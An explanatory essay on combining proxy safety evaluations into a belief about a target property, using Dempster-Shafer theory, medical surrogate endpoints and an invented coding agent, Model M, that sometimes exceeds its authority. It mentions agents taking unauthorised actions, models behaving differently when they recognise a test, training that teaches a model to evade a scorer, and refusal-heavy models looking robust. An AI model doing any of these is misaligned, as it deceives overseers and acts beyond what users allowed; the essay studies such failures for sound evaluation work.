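# Combining Evidence from Proxy Safety Evaluations into a Belief about a Target Property

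## The problem, the basic concepts and a running example

Developers and regulators often have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release, and the decision usually depends on a fact that no available test measures directly. They may want to know how often a software agent will act outside its authority once thousands of customers are using it. Such a fact is the *target property*. They have to rely on *proxy evaluations*, which are benchmarks, red-team exercises and other tests that give evidence about the target property without measuring it directly. Combining the evidence means turning several results, some of them weak or conflicting, into one stated degree of confidence about the target property.

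Several mathematical methods exist for combining such evidence. Bayesian probability is the most familiar. Dempster-Shafer theory, a calculus of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, separately measures the support for a claim, the support against it, and ignorance. Subjective logic and interval probability are related alternatives. Engineers have used Dempster-Shafer theory for decades, but its use on AI risk is new. Lohn (2026) had not yet seen anyone explore the theory's two central measures for AI risk when he wrote *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. His worked examples combine hypothetical experts' opinions on catastrophe, not test results.

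### Why the tests measure something else

Some target properties are too dangerous to test directly, such as whether a model helps people build a bioweapon. Evaluators instead move in steps from the original question to easier ones. According to a CSET explainer on safety evaluations, they start from the broad concern, pick a worrying outcome, and then pick something measurable to stand in for that outcome, such as a score on a biology benchmark or the time a volunteer saves when planning a hypothetical attack.

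Other target properties are harmless to test but still can't be measured directly before release. Developers must make the release decision before seeing the months of use that would show whether the property holds. The failure may also be rare enough that a test of practical size would probably miss it. And nobody knows in advance exactly what mix of tasks users will bring, so even a very large test will use a somewhat different mix.

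A benchmark grades a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A high score shows that the model can answer those questions, though a developer may have tuned the model to the test, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. In a red-team exercise, people try to get past a system's safeguards or provoke bad behaviour. If they fail, the result shows only that these people, with their skills and the time they had, did not find a way. Differences between participants can also outweigh the effect being studied. CSET cites a RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

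### Three separate doubts

Anyone who infers a target property from a proxy evaluation faces three doubts, which are worth separating because they need different remedies.

The most familiar kind of doubt is *sampling error*. A test has a limited number of trials, so its result depends partly on luck. An agent that oversteps in one task out of 100 still has about a 60% chance of completing 50 tasks without overstepping. With 500 tasks, that chance falls to under 1%. Statistics handles sampling error better than any other kind of doubt, and running more trials reduces it.

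More trials do not reduce *doubt about the link*. The link is the assumption that lets us infer the target property from what the proxy measured, for example that an agent behaves in a simulated office as it would in a real one. In an example from Lohn's brief, an analysis may show that AI models advocate tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. Even if that figure is accurate for the simulation, we still do not know how closely today's world resembles the two-power standoff in the study, or how much human leaders would defer to a model's advice. Running the simulation another thousand times would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not answer either question.

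Sampling error is easy to confuse with the uncertainty that comes from using surrogate data. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022) group both under "parameter uncertainty" and note that more reliable evidence can reduce it. For sampling error, that evidence is more runs of the same test, while surrogate data requires some check on whether the surrogate tracks what it stands in for.

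Then there is *doubt about whether results share a source of error*. In the talk *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016), a founder of Dempster-Shafer theory, gives the example of two friends, Betty and Sally, who each report hearing a burglar in his house. They have not spoken to each other, but both might have mistaken the noise of a dog for a burglar. If there was a dog, the second report adds little to the first. Similarly, if a faulty grading script overlooks violations, ten test suites that rely on it may all come back clean for that reason. The doubt concerns the results as a group, so an analyst who inspects each test on its own can miss it.

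### Mass, belief, plausibility and ignorance

An ordinary probability combines all of these doubts into one number. The usual complaint is that this number mixes randomness (*aleatoric* uncertainty) with lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). Lohn illustrates the difference with a die. Someone about to roll it has seen only three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. For simplicity, each of the other three also has either a star or nothing. Which side comes up is random, but what is on the hidden sides is already fixed, and the roller just doesn't know it.

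Dempster-Shafer theory describes this situation with a *mass function*, an assignment of weights that sum to one. Unlike a probability distribution, a mass function can give weight to a set of possible answers as well as to a single answer, and weight on a set is not divided among its members. Here the possible answers are "star" and "blank". One roll in six lands on the known star, so "star" gets a mass of 1/6. Two in six land on a known blank, so "blank" gets 2/6. The remaining 3/6 of rolls land on a hidden side, where nothing favours one answer over the other, so that mass goes to the set {star, blank}. Mass on the whole set of answers, which supports no particular answer, is called *ignorance*.

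Two quantities follow from the masses. *Belief* in a claim is the total mass that implies it. *Plausibility* is the total mass that does not contradict it. Denœux (2016), in *Representation of evidence*, gives the general formulas, in which $m$ is the mass function, $A$ is the set of answers that would make the claim true, and $B$ runs over all the sets that carry mass:

$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B) \qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B)=1-Bel(\text{not }A)$$

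For the die, belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility of a star is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, because the hidden sides might all have stars. It also equals one minus the 2/6 belief in a blank. A blank has belief 2/6 and plausibility 5/6. In both cases the gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, which is the ignorance. People used to probability are most surprised that the two beliefs add up to only a half, which means that low belief in a star is no reason to expect a blank.

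Lohn gives a single probability of 1/3 for a star, because one of the three visible sides has one. This amounts to setting the ignorance aside and comparing only the mass for a star with the mass for a blank. Guo and colleagues describe a later variant of the theory that splits the mass on a set evenly among its members when a decision has to be made. Under that rule, the probability of a star is 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12. Both calculations use the same three visible sides, so the results differ only because of the convention each uses for handling ignorance.

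*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, makes the same point with the example of a failed machine. One of three components, A, B or C, must have caused the failure. An expert on component A gives it a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about B or C. A conventional analysis could then assign 0.35 to each of the other two, a precise split for which the expert has no evidence. A mass function can assign the remaining 0.7 to the set {B, C} without dividing it between them.

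Information is also lost in the other direction. An expert who gives a 0.25 probability of catastrophe might, under Lohn's conversion method, have masses of 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against it and no ignorance. The same probability could also come from masses of 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A regulator who hears only "25%" can't tell the two cases apart, but would presumably want to pay for more research only in the second.

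If all the mass sits on single answers, belief, plausibility and probability are the same number. If all of it sits on the whole set, every claim that is still open has belief 0 and plausibility 1. Between these extremes, belief and plausibility can sometimes be read as the lowest and highest values that the true probability could take. In the die example, the chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn warns that this reading can fail once someone combines conflicting sources. Denœux shows that the bounds are mathematically sound for any one mass function, but denies that the theory is about unknown probabilities.

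His reason is that the theory's basic picture is a message of uncertain meaning, which is closer to a safety test than a die is. In his example, a murder has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports seeing a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time, and if he was drunk that night, his report is worthless. So a mass of 0.8 goes to {Peter, John} and 0.2 goes to the set of all three suspects. The belief that Peter did it is 0, because the report doesn't distinguish him from John, but the plausibility that he did it is 1. The plausibility that Mary did it is 0.2.

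Shafer's friend Betty shows what happens to the other side of the question. He gives her a 0.9 probability of being reliable, and she tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. His belief that a limb fell is 0.9. His belief that no limb fell is 0, where a probability would have to be 0.1. The zero means only that her testimony gives him no reason to think the car is fine. A clean safety test with a doubtful link has much the same shape. If the link holds, the result supports the claim of safety, and if it fails, the result is uninformative, which is different from being evidence of danger. (The comparison does assume that the analyst has no idea what an unreliable source would report. Someone who knows that Betty lies in a predictable way is in a different position.)

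The mathematics comes from Arthur Dempster's 1967 paper, *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. Dempster began with ordinary probabilities for one set of outcomes and linked each outcome to a set of answers to another question. In the die example, the outcomes are the six sides, and each hidden side is linked to both answers. This gives every claim a lower and an upper probability. Dempster also gave a rule for combining sources. Several later rules are based on it and differ mainly in how they treat contradictory results. Glenn Shafer renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" in his doctoral dissertation and built a general theory of evidence on them in a 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*.

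In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) says part of the book's appeal to readers was that it represents ignorance by zero belief on both sides of a question. He also repeats the book's condition for using Dempster's rule, that the sources be "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". The two reports of a burglar do not meet this condition. Shafer claims only that the theory, like Bayesian probability, is a calculus that may or may not give persuasive results on a given problem. The new measures also do not make the inputs any better. Lohn concedes that experts who state a belief and a plausibility are still quantifying something they cannot know, and that they have had far more practice with probabilities.

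### An invented example: Model M

The running example and its numbers are invented. Model M is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Its developer must decide whether to release it. Claim S is that M exceeds its authority in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks during its first six months of deployment. Claim U is the negation of S. Exactly one of them is true, so {S, U} contains all the possible answers. Mass on {S, U} represents ignorance about which claim is true. Belief in S is the mass on S alone, and the plausibility of S is one minus the mass on U.

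The developer has three results.

| Test | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gave M 500 simulated tasks designed to tempt it into exceeding its authority | No violation |
| B | Ran five separate red-team campaigns against M | Nothing. The same procedure succeeds in 40% of campaigns against a positive control |
| C | Put M through one long simulated project | One violation, which they then reproduced |

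Test A comes closest to measuring a rate, but 500 tasks is a small sample for a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The tasks also contain more temptation than most ordinary work, which makes the clean result stronger evidence. But they are simulated, which weakens that evidence if M behaves differently in a simulation.

Test B doesn't produce a rate. The red team looked for a way to make M misbehave and didn't find one. An incompetent red team would also find nothing, so the test includes a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the fault. With a 40% success rate, a campaign misses the fault in the control more often than it finds it. Five campaigns are more likely to find a fault than one, provided that they don't all miss for the same reason.

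Test C is the hardest to interpret. The testers reproduced the violation, so it was not a one-off glitch or a logging mistake, and M can exceed its authority under at least one set of conditions. But S allows violations in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and we can't tell from one project how often real users will create the same conditions. M may overstep only in long projects, which Test A might have missed. Or the cause may be something peculiar to this project that few customers will ever encounter.

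## Stating the target property and the assumptions that link each test to it

As worded so far, Claim S would be hard to prove wrong. Suppose a customer complains that M installed a software package nobody asked for. The developer could answer that installing packages is part of the job, that the customer was running an old version, or that the customer had switched off a safeguard. Any of these answers might be fair, but if the developer can pick one after the event, no evidence will ever count against S.

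### A claim that could turn out false

To prevent this, the developer has to fix six things before looking at any results: the version of the system, its safeguards, its users, the period, the event that counts as a failure, and the threshold. For Model M, the full claim might read:

> In the six months after release, M takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tasks that paying customers give it. M is the release version with its release system prompt, tool permissions and monitoring. An action is unauthorised if neither the user nor the customer's administrator has authorised it.

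A product name isn't enough to identify the version. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, recommends recording access dates, a checksum of the model's weights, the sampling settings and the exact system prompt, because even small changes to a prompt may affect safety judgments. If the developer rewrites M's system prompt in the second month, S no longer covers the product customers are using.

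The definition of the event mostly settles the complaint about the software package. Installing it was a violation if neither the user nor the administrator had authorised it, even if it caused no harm. The developer still has to decide in advance whether a request to "get the tests running" authorises M to install whatever the tests need.

The threshold also needs a unit, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. The choice of unit can change the rate greatly.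 Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, calculates that if each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, an attacker who samples 392 responses has about a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful response. For Model M, the developer has to say whether a customer who reruns a failed job five times has given M one task or five.

With all this in place, reviewers could show that S is false. They could draw 10,000 tasks at random from the six months of logs and check each one. They would expect about 10 violations if M's true rate were 1 in 1,000, so if they found 30, S would almost certainly be false.

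### The link as a conditional

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, borrow a scheme from measurement research that splits an inference into data, a claim, and a warrant that connects the two. The warrant is the link. The clearest way to write one down is as an "if … then" sentence. For Test A:

> If the violation rate on these tempting tasks is below 1 in 100, then S.

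The 500 clean tasks are evidence only about the "if" half. They would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1 in 100, so the rate is probably lower. Inferring S from that lower rate requires the link.

The link starts from 1 in 100, although the threshold in S is 1 in 1,000, because most real tasks are less tempting than the test tasks. Suppose 5% of customers' tasks are as tempting as the test tasks, and M oversteps in 1 in 100 of those. They contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the overall rate, which is half the threshold. S is then true only if M oversteps in fewer than about 1 in 1,900 of the remaining tasks. If 10% of real tasks were that tempting, they alone would bring the overall rate to the threshold.

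The one-line link combines four assumptions. The test has to measure the intended construct, meaning the property that the claim is about. The test inputs have to stand in a known relation to the inputs in deployment. Behaviour under test has to carry over to deployment. The scorer has to count the right events. The table shows what each assumption requires for Model M.

| | Test A: 500 tempting tasks | Test B: five red-team campaigns | Test C: one long project |
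|---|---|---|---|
| Link | If the violation rate on these tasks is below 1 in 100, then S | If M has no fault as easy to find as the control's, then S | If M exceeds its authority under the conditions of this project, then U |
| Construct | M showed restraint and did not simply refuse or fail the tasks | Any fault that made S false would resemble the control's | The violation is of the kind that S counts |
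| Inputs | Real tasks are much less tempting, and the test left out no risky kind of task | Customers do not create dangerous situations that the red team never tried | The same conditions recur in enough real tasks |
| Carry-over | M does not behave better because it recognises a simulation | M is no better than the control at recognising a red team | M did not overstep only because the project was simulated |
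| Scoring | The scorer notices violations | The red team recognises a success when it has one | Nobody had in fact authorised the action |

For Test A, the construct part could fail if M gave up on most of the tasks, because it would then have had few chances to overstep. The AIMS Lab chapter describes the same problem in red-teaming, where a model that refuses every sensitive request, including legitimate ones, looks robust to attack. The developer can check this by counting how many of the 500 tasks M completed.

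The scoring part has a simple formula. If $\alpha$ is the true violation rate, the AIMS Lab chapter gives the rate that an imperfect scorer will report on average as

$$\text{reported rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here TPR is the share of real violations that the scorer flags, and FPR is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Suppose Test A's scorer has an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 50%. A model with a true violation rate of 1 in 100 would then have an 8% chance of finishing 500 tasks with no flagged violations, compared with less than 1% if the scorer caught every violation. The developer could estimate the TPR by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the scorer flags.

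Test B depends heavily on the positive control, because the developer has to assume that the 40% success rate would also apply to M if M had a similar fault. Kaur points out that this assumption fails if the target behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated. In that case the 40% is too high for M, and five campaigns that found nothing are weaker evidence than they seem.

Test C needs almost no linking assumption to support the claim that M *can* exceed its authority, but its link to U depends on how often the project's conditions arise in real tasks. If M oversteps every time they arise, those conditions alone make S false only if they occur in at least 1 in 1,000 tasks. If M oversteps half of the time, the threshold is 1 in 500. The developer might be able to roughly estimate this frequency from usage logs of an earlier product.

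### Why a clean result sets no limit without a link

Kaur argues that a clean test result does not by itself put any limit on the failure rate in deployment. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test tasks and $P$ the distribution of deployment tasks. Suppose M violates its authority on every task in some set $A$ and on no others. Its violation rate is then $Q(A)$ in the test and $P(A)$ in deployment. Mathematically, $Q(A)$ can be almost zero while $P(A)$ is almost one. A clean result is evidence that $Q(A)$ is small, but any conclusion about $P(A)$ needs an assumption that relates $P$ to $Q$.

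In a less extreme and more realistic case, none of Test A's tasks takes M longer than an hour, but 5% of customers' tasks do. M never oversteps in short tasks and oversteps in 1 in 10 long ones. Its violation rate in deployment is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is five times the threshold in S. Test A would still show no violations, even with five million tasks instead of 500. Test C, which used a long project, could have revealed the problem.

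One assumption that does set a limit is that no kind of task is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in the test. If M also behaves the same way in both settings, with a probability $h(x)$ of a violation on task $x$, then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)\;\le\; k\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x)$$

so the deployment rate is at most $k$ times the test rate. The example above breaks this assumption, since long tasks are absent from the test and no finite $k$ will do. But even when the assumption holds, it can't deliver all of Test A's link. Both distributions sum to one, so $k$ is never less than 1, and a test rate below 1 in 100 can't give a limit below 1 in 100 for deployment. The remaining factor of ten has to come from the assumption that M oversteps far less often when nothing tempts it. That seems plausible, but Test A contained no ordinary tasks, so it offers no evidence either way.

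Kaur also compared the wording of two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur notes that the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

When usage data exist, an evaluator can combine them with test results in a formula. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful content and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about three times as high for sexual content. But sexual requests made up 5.93% of real queries and hateful ones only 0.14%, so the expected rate of harmful requests that are not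 refused is about 9 in 1,000 queries for sexual content and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content, a ratio of about 130. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not match its own formula.) The calculation still relies on the assumption that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts.

### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Medical researchers have dealt with proxies for much longer. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, something that changes sooner and they hope will predict the outcome they care about. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), Prentice proposed a deliberately restrictive standard, under which a measurement counts as a surrogate endpoint only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test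 of whether it affects the true endpoint.

*Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for judging surrogates, sets out the conditions that Prentice derived from this definition. The surrogate has to predict the true endpoint. An effect of the treatment on the surrogate has to change the average risk of the true endpoint. And the surrogate has to capture everything that the treatment does to the true endpoint. Leaving out the details of timing, with $X$ for the surrogate, $Y$ for the true endpoint and $Z$ for the treatment, this last condition is

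$$P(Y\mid X,Z)=P(Y\mid X)$$

In other words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the outcome any better. Few surrogates are likely to meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

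Ignoring the standard can be deadly, though. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms). Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

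Suppose 40% of untreated patients have arrhythmias, and 20% of those patients die, compared with 5% of the others. The overall death rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. A drug reduces the share with arrhythmias to 10%, but its toxicity adds 10 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death. The death rate becomes 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 15% = 16.5%. Arrhythmias still predict death among both treated and untreated patients, but the toxicity doesn't act through this surrogate, so anyone who measures only arrhythmias will miss the harm.

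*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, taken from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. The conditions are that better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, that the treatment does not worsen the surrogate, and that the treatment does not worsen the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. The toxic drug breaks only the last condition. Checking that condition requires outcome data from treated patients, and researchers use surrogates because they lack such data. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) raises this objection to an earlier set of conditions.

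In AI development, the closest equivalent of a treatment is a change to the system. Suppose the developer had trained M on tasks like those in Test A until it stopped overstepping. M might have learned restraint, or it might have learned to recognise such tasks or to overstep in ways the scorer misses. In the last two cases, the test result would improve while behaviour in deployment stayed the same or got worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and training rewards as two cases of one problem, in which optimisation can expose a mismatch between a proxy and its target. After training on a test, or on anything similar, a developer therefore can't reuse the linking assumption that was reasonable before.

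The analogy is limited because Prentice's criteria are for comparing treatments, while S is about an absolute rate. A test could meet all the criteria and correctly show that a new version of M oversteps less than the old one, without showing that either version stays below 1 in 1,000.

### Whether the test measures the intended construct

Most evaluators assume the construct part of the link. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), they found that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of the concept or none, and slightly less than half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured it. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks use isolated, single-turn interactions, which are a poor match for an agent like M that works through long tasks.

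Two studies from 2026 tested this part of the link with data. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, to test whether HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, measures a single tendency to refuse such requests. If it does, one hidden score per model and the difficulty of each request should be enough to predict which requests the model refuses. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them. The best method with a single score per model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. With separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, the error fell to 0.258.

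Copyright requests account for much of the difference, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When the researchers removed those requests, separate scores still had an advantage, though a smaller one. They don't claim this proves there are two distinct tendencies. They relied on HELM's scoring by two language-model judges and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scorer.

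The same question arises for M. "Exceeding its authority" might cover deleting files without permission, using a password it found, and emailing people outside the company. If these tendencies aren't correlated, and 480 of Test A's 500 tasks involve files, the clean result is weak evidence about whether M would use a password it found. The developer would do better to write a separate link for each kind of violation.

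*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models similarly, but benchmarks claiming to measure the same safety concept often did not. Among benchmarks of refusal and of bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their similarity better than whether they claimed to measure the same concept. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

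Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently, in which case two good benchmarks could disagree. Whether or not the benchmarks are well made, their labels are not evidence that they measure the property named in the target claim.

### Links across many models and links for one model

Suppose the construct is sound, and a study finds that models with low violation rates on a test also have low violation rates in deployment. This finding is not enough to link the test to S for Model M, because S is about one model, and an individual model can depart substantially from even a strong correlation across models.

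Suppose the study finds a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithms of the two rates, and that deployment rates vary across models with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. This leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance unexplained, so individual models scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44 powers of ten. If the scatter is roughly normal and the predicted rate for M is 1 in 2,000, the 95% range runs from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 280. The prediction favours S, but a substantial part of the range is above the threshold. This range also assumes that M is a typical member of the group, which is doubtful if its design is new or its developer trained it for the test.

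Medical statisticians distinguish two kinds of evidence about a surrogate. *Individual-level* surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. *Trial-level* surrogacy means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains that researchers can have the first without the second because a treatment may change only the surrogate. If models take the place of patients, a correlation across models between test results and behavior in deployment is individual-level evidence. It might arise because careful developers produce models that do well on both, so training a model to do better on the test need not change how it behaves elsewhere.

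The correlations that Desai and colleagues report are across models, so they can't show what happens when a developer changes one model. To learn that, the developer would have to vary M itself, for example by trying several training changes or system prompts. It could then run each version through Test A and a small monitored release, and see whether the versions that improve on the test also overstep less with real users. This is equivalent to trial-level evidence, which medical researchers get by pooling several trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* cautions that even a high trial-level correlation does not prove that the surrogate lies on the causal path to the outcome. For violations as rare as 1 in 1,000, each small release would also need thousands of tasks before the developer could tell the versions apart.

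## Checking whether proxies have tracked their targets

A developer who can't run a monitored release for every version of M can still ask how well similar tests have tracked their targets in the past. Answering that requires measurements of both a proxy and something closer to its target, which few people have made. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks rarely state which real-world quantity a score approximates. They conclude that without calibration against outcomes in the field, such scores fail to track real-world harm. That is probably too strong, because an uncalibrated score might track harm quite well without anyone knowing it. Most existing studies compare one test with a second, more realistic test rather than with the target itself.

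### Written biology tests and laboratory work

One study about biological weapons came unusually close to measuring its target. Developers give models written biology tests because they worry that novices will use the models to do dangerous laboratory work. By 2025, models did very well on these tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) cites a result in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

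*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether these scores translate into laboratory skill. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory working alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They had chosen the models for their scores on the VCT and other biology benchmarks, and the models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

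Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

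More sensitive measures point towards a modest benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. An analysis that pooled all five tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that the models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on written and computer-based tasks, with 57 novices and several of the same models. Across eight benchmarks, novices with language models were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices without them. On the VCT, novices with language models also outscored experts without them, 27.7% to 22.2%.

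| Task | Study | Without language models | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (written) | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology design task (on a computer) | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Cell culture (laboratory) | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
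| Three core tasks (laboratory) | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The ratios are not quite comparable. When 55% of people succeed without help, assistance can raise the rate by a factor of at most 1.8. Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, and they still differ a lot, at about 7 for the VCT and 1.8 for cell culture. The two studies also used different people and tasks, but language models still probably helped novices much less in the laboratory than on the written test. The laboratory trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

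Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models; 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. More use didn't predict more success in cell culture, though, so practice alone may not close the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching.

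Part of the loss occurs even on written tests. On LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, the best model working alone scored 60.5%, while novices using models scored 42.2%. A developer who tests only the model will therefore overestimate how well novices using it can do on such a test.

Scores on written tests have risen since the trial. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer model, Beam, answered 52% of the text-only VCT questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for experts. These are the developer's own figures, and they can't be compared directly with scores on the full test, which includes questions with images. They also don't measure how much Beam would help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models will improve and people will get better at using them.

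### Proxies that predicted well

Some proxies have tracked their targets better. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. The researchers compared it with a separate test, in which they gave each model 50 forbidden requests using three published jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals). Models that were safer on AgentHarm also tended to be safer on the jailbreak test, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge.

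The interval around that figure is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the result held when a different model graded the AgentHarm responses (0.67). It is more sensitive to missing data. Two models could not complete AgentHarm, and if both had scored very well on it, the interval would include zero. Wang and colleagues point out that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so agreement between them is not evidence of general safety. This matters less to a developer who only needs to know about harmful compliance. A link between two tests of the same narrow property may be easier to establish than a link between one test and "safety".

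Two other benchmarks in the study are also meant to measure agent safety but, unlike AgentHarm, they predicted the jailbreak results poorly. R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, had a correlation of −0.11 with those results. InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, had a correlation of 0.21.

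Scores on written tests of general knowledge also predicted success on simulated customer-service tasks, which are more realistic than the tests. The correlation was 0.60 across 20 models. The prediction may have been better than in the biology laboratory partly because the model did the tasks itself, with no novice in between.

The carry-over assumption is especially important for an agent like M, because evaluators often test a model on its own and then deploy it inside a *scaffold*, software that manages its work on a task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several copies of the model. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras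 had set in advance. On average, the direct score was a good guide to the score inside these two scaffolds.

The exception was a scaffold that splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model, and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points. Splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options, so most copies saw an open-ended question. Elsewhere in the study, the same format change shifted scores on the same questions by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras used a different scoring method for each format, so these shifts may not reflect any change in the models' behaviour.

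Averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a developer should test M in the exact scaffold that customers will use. (Claude Opus 4.6 also did most of the work of building the evaluation software, which is one reason Gringras asks for an independent replication.)

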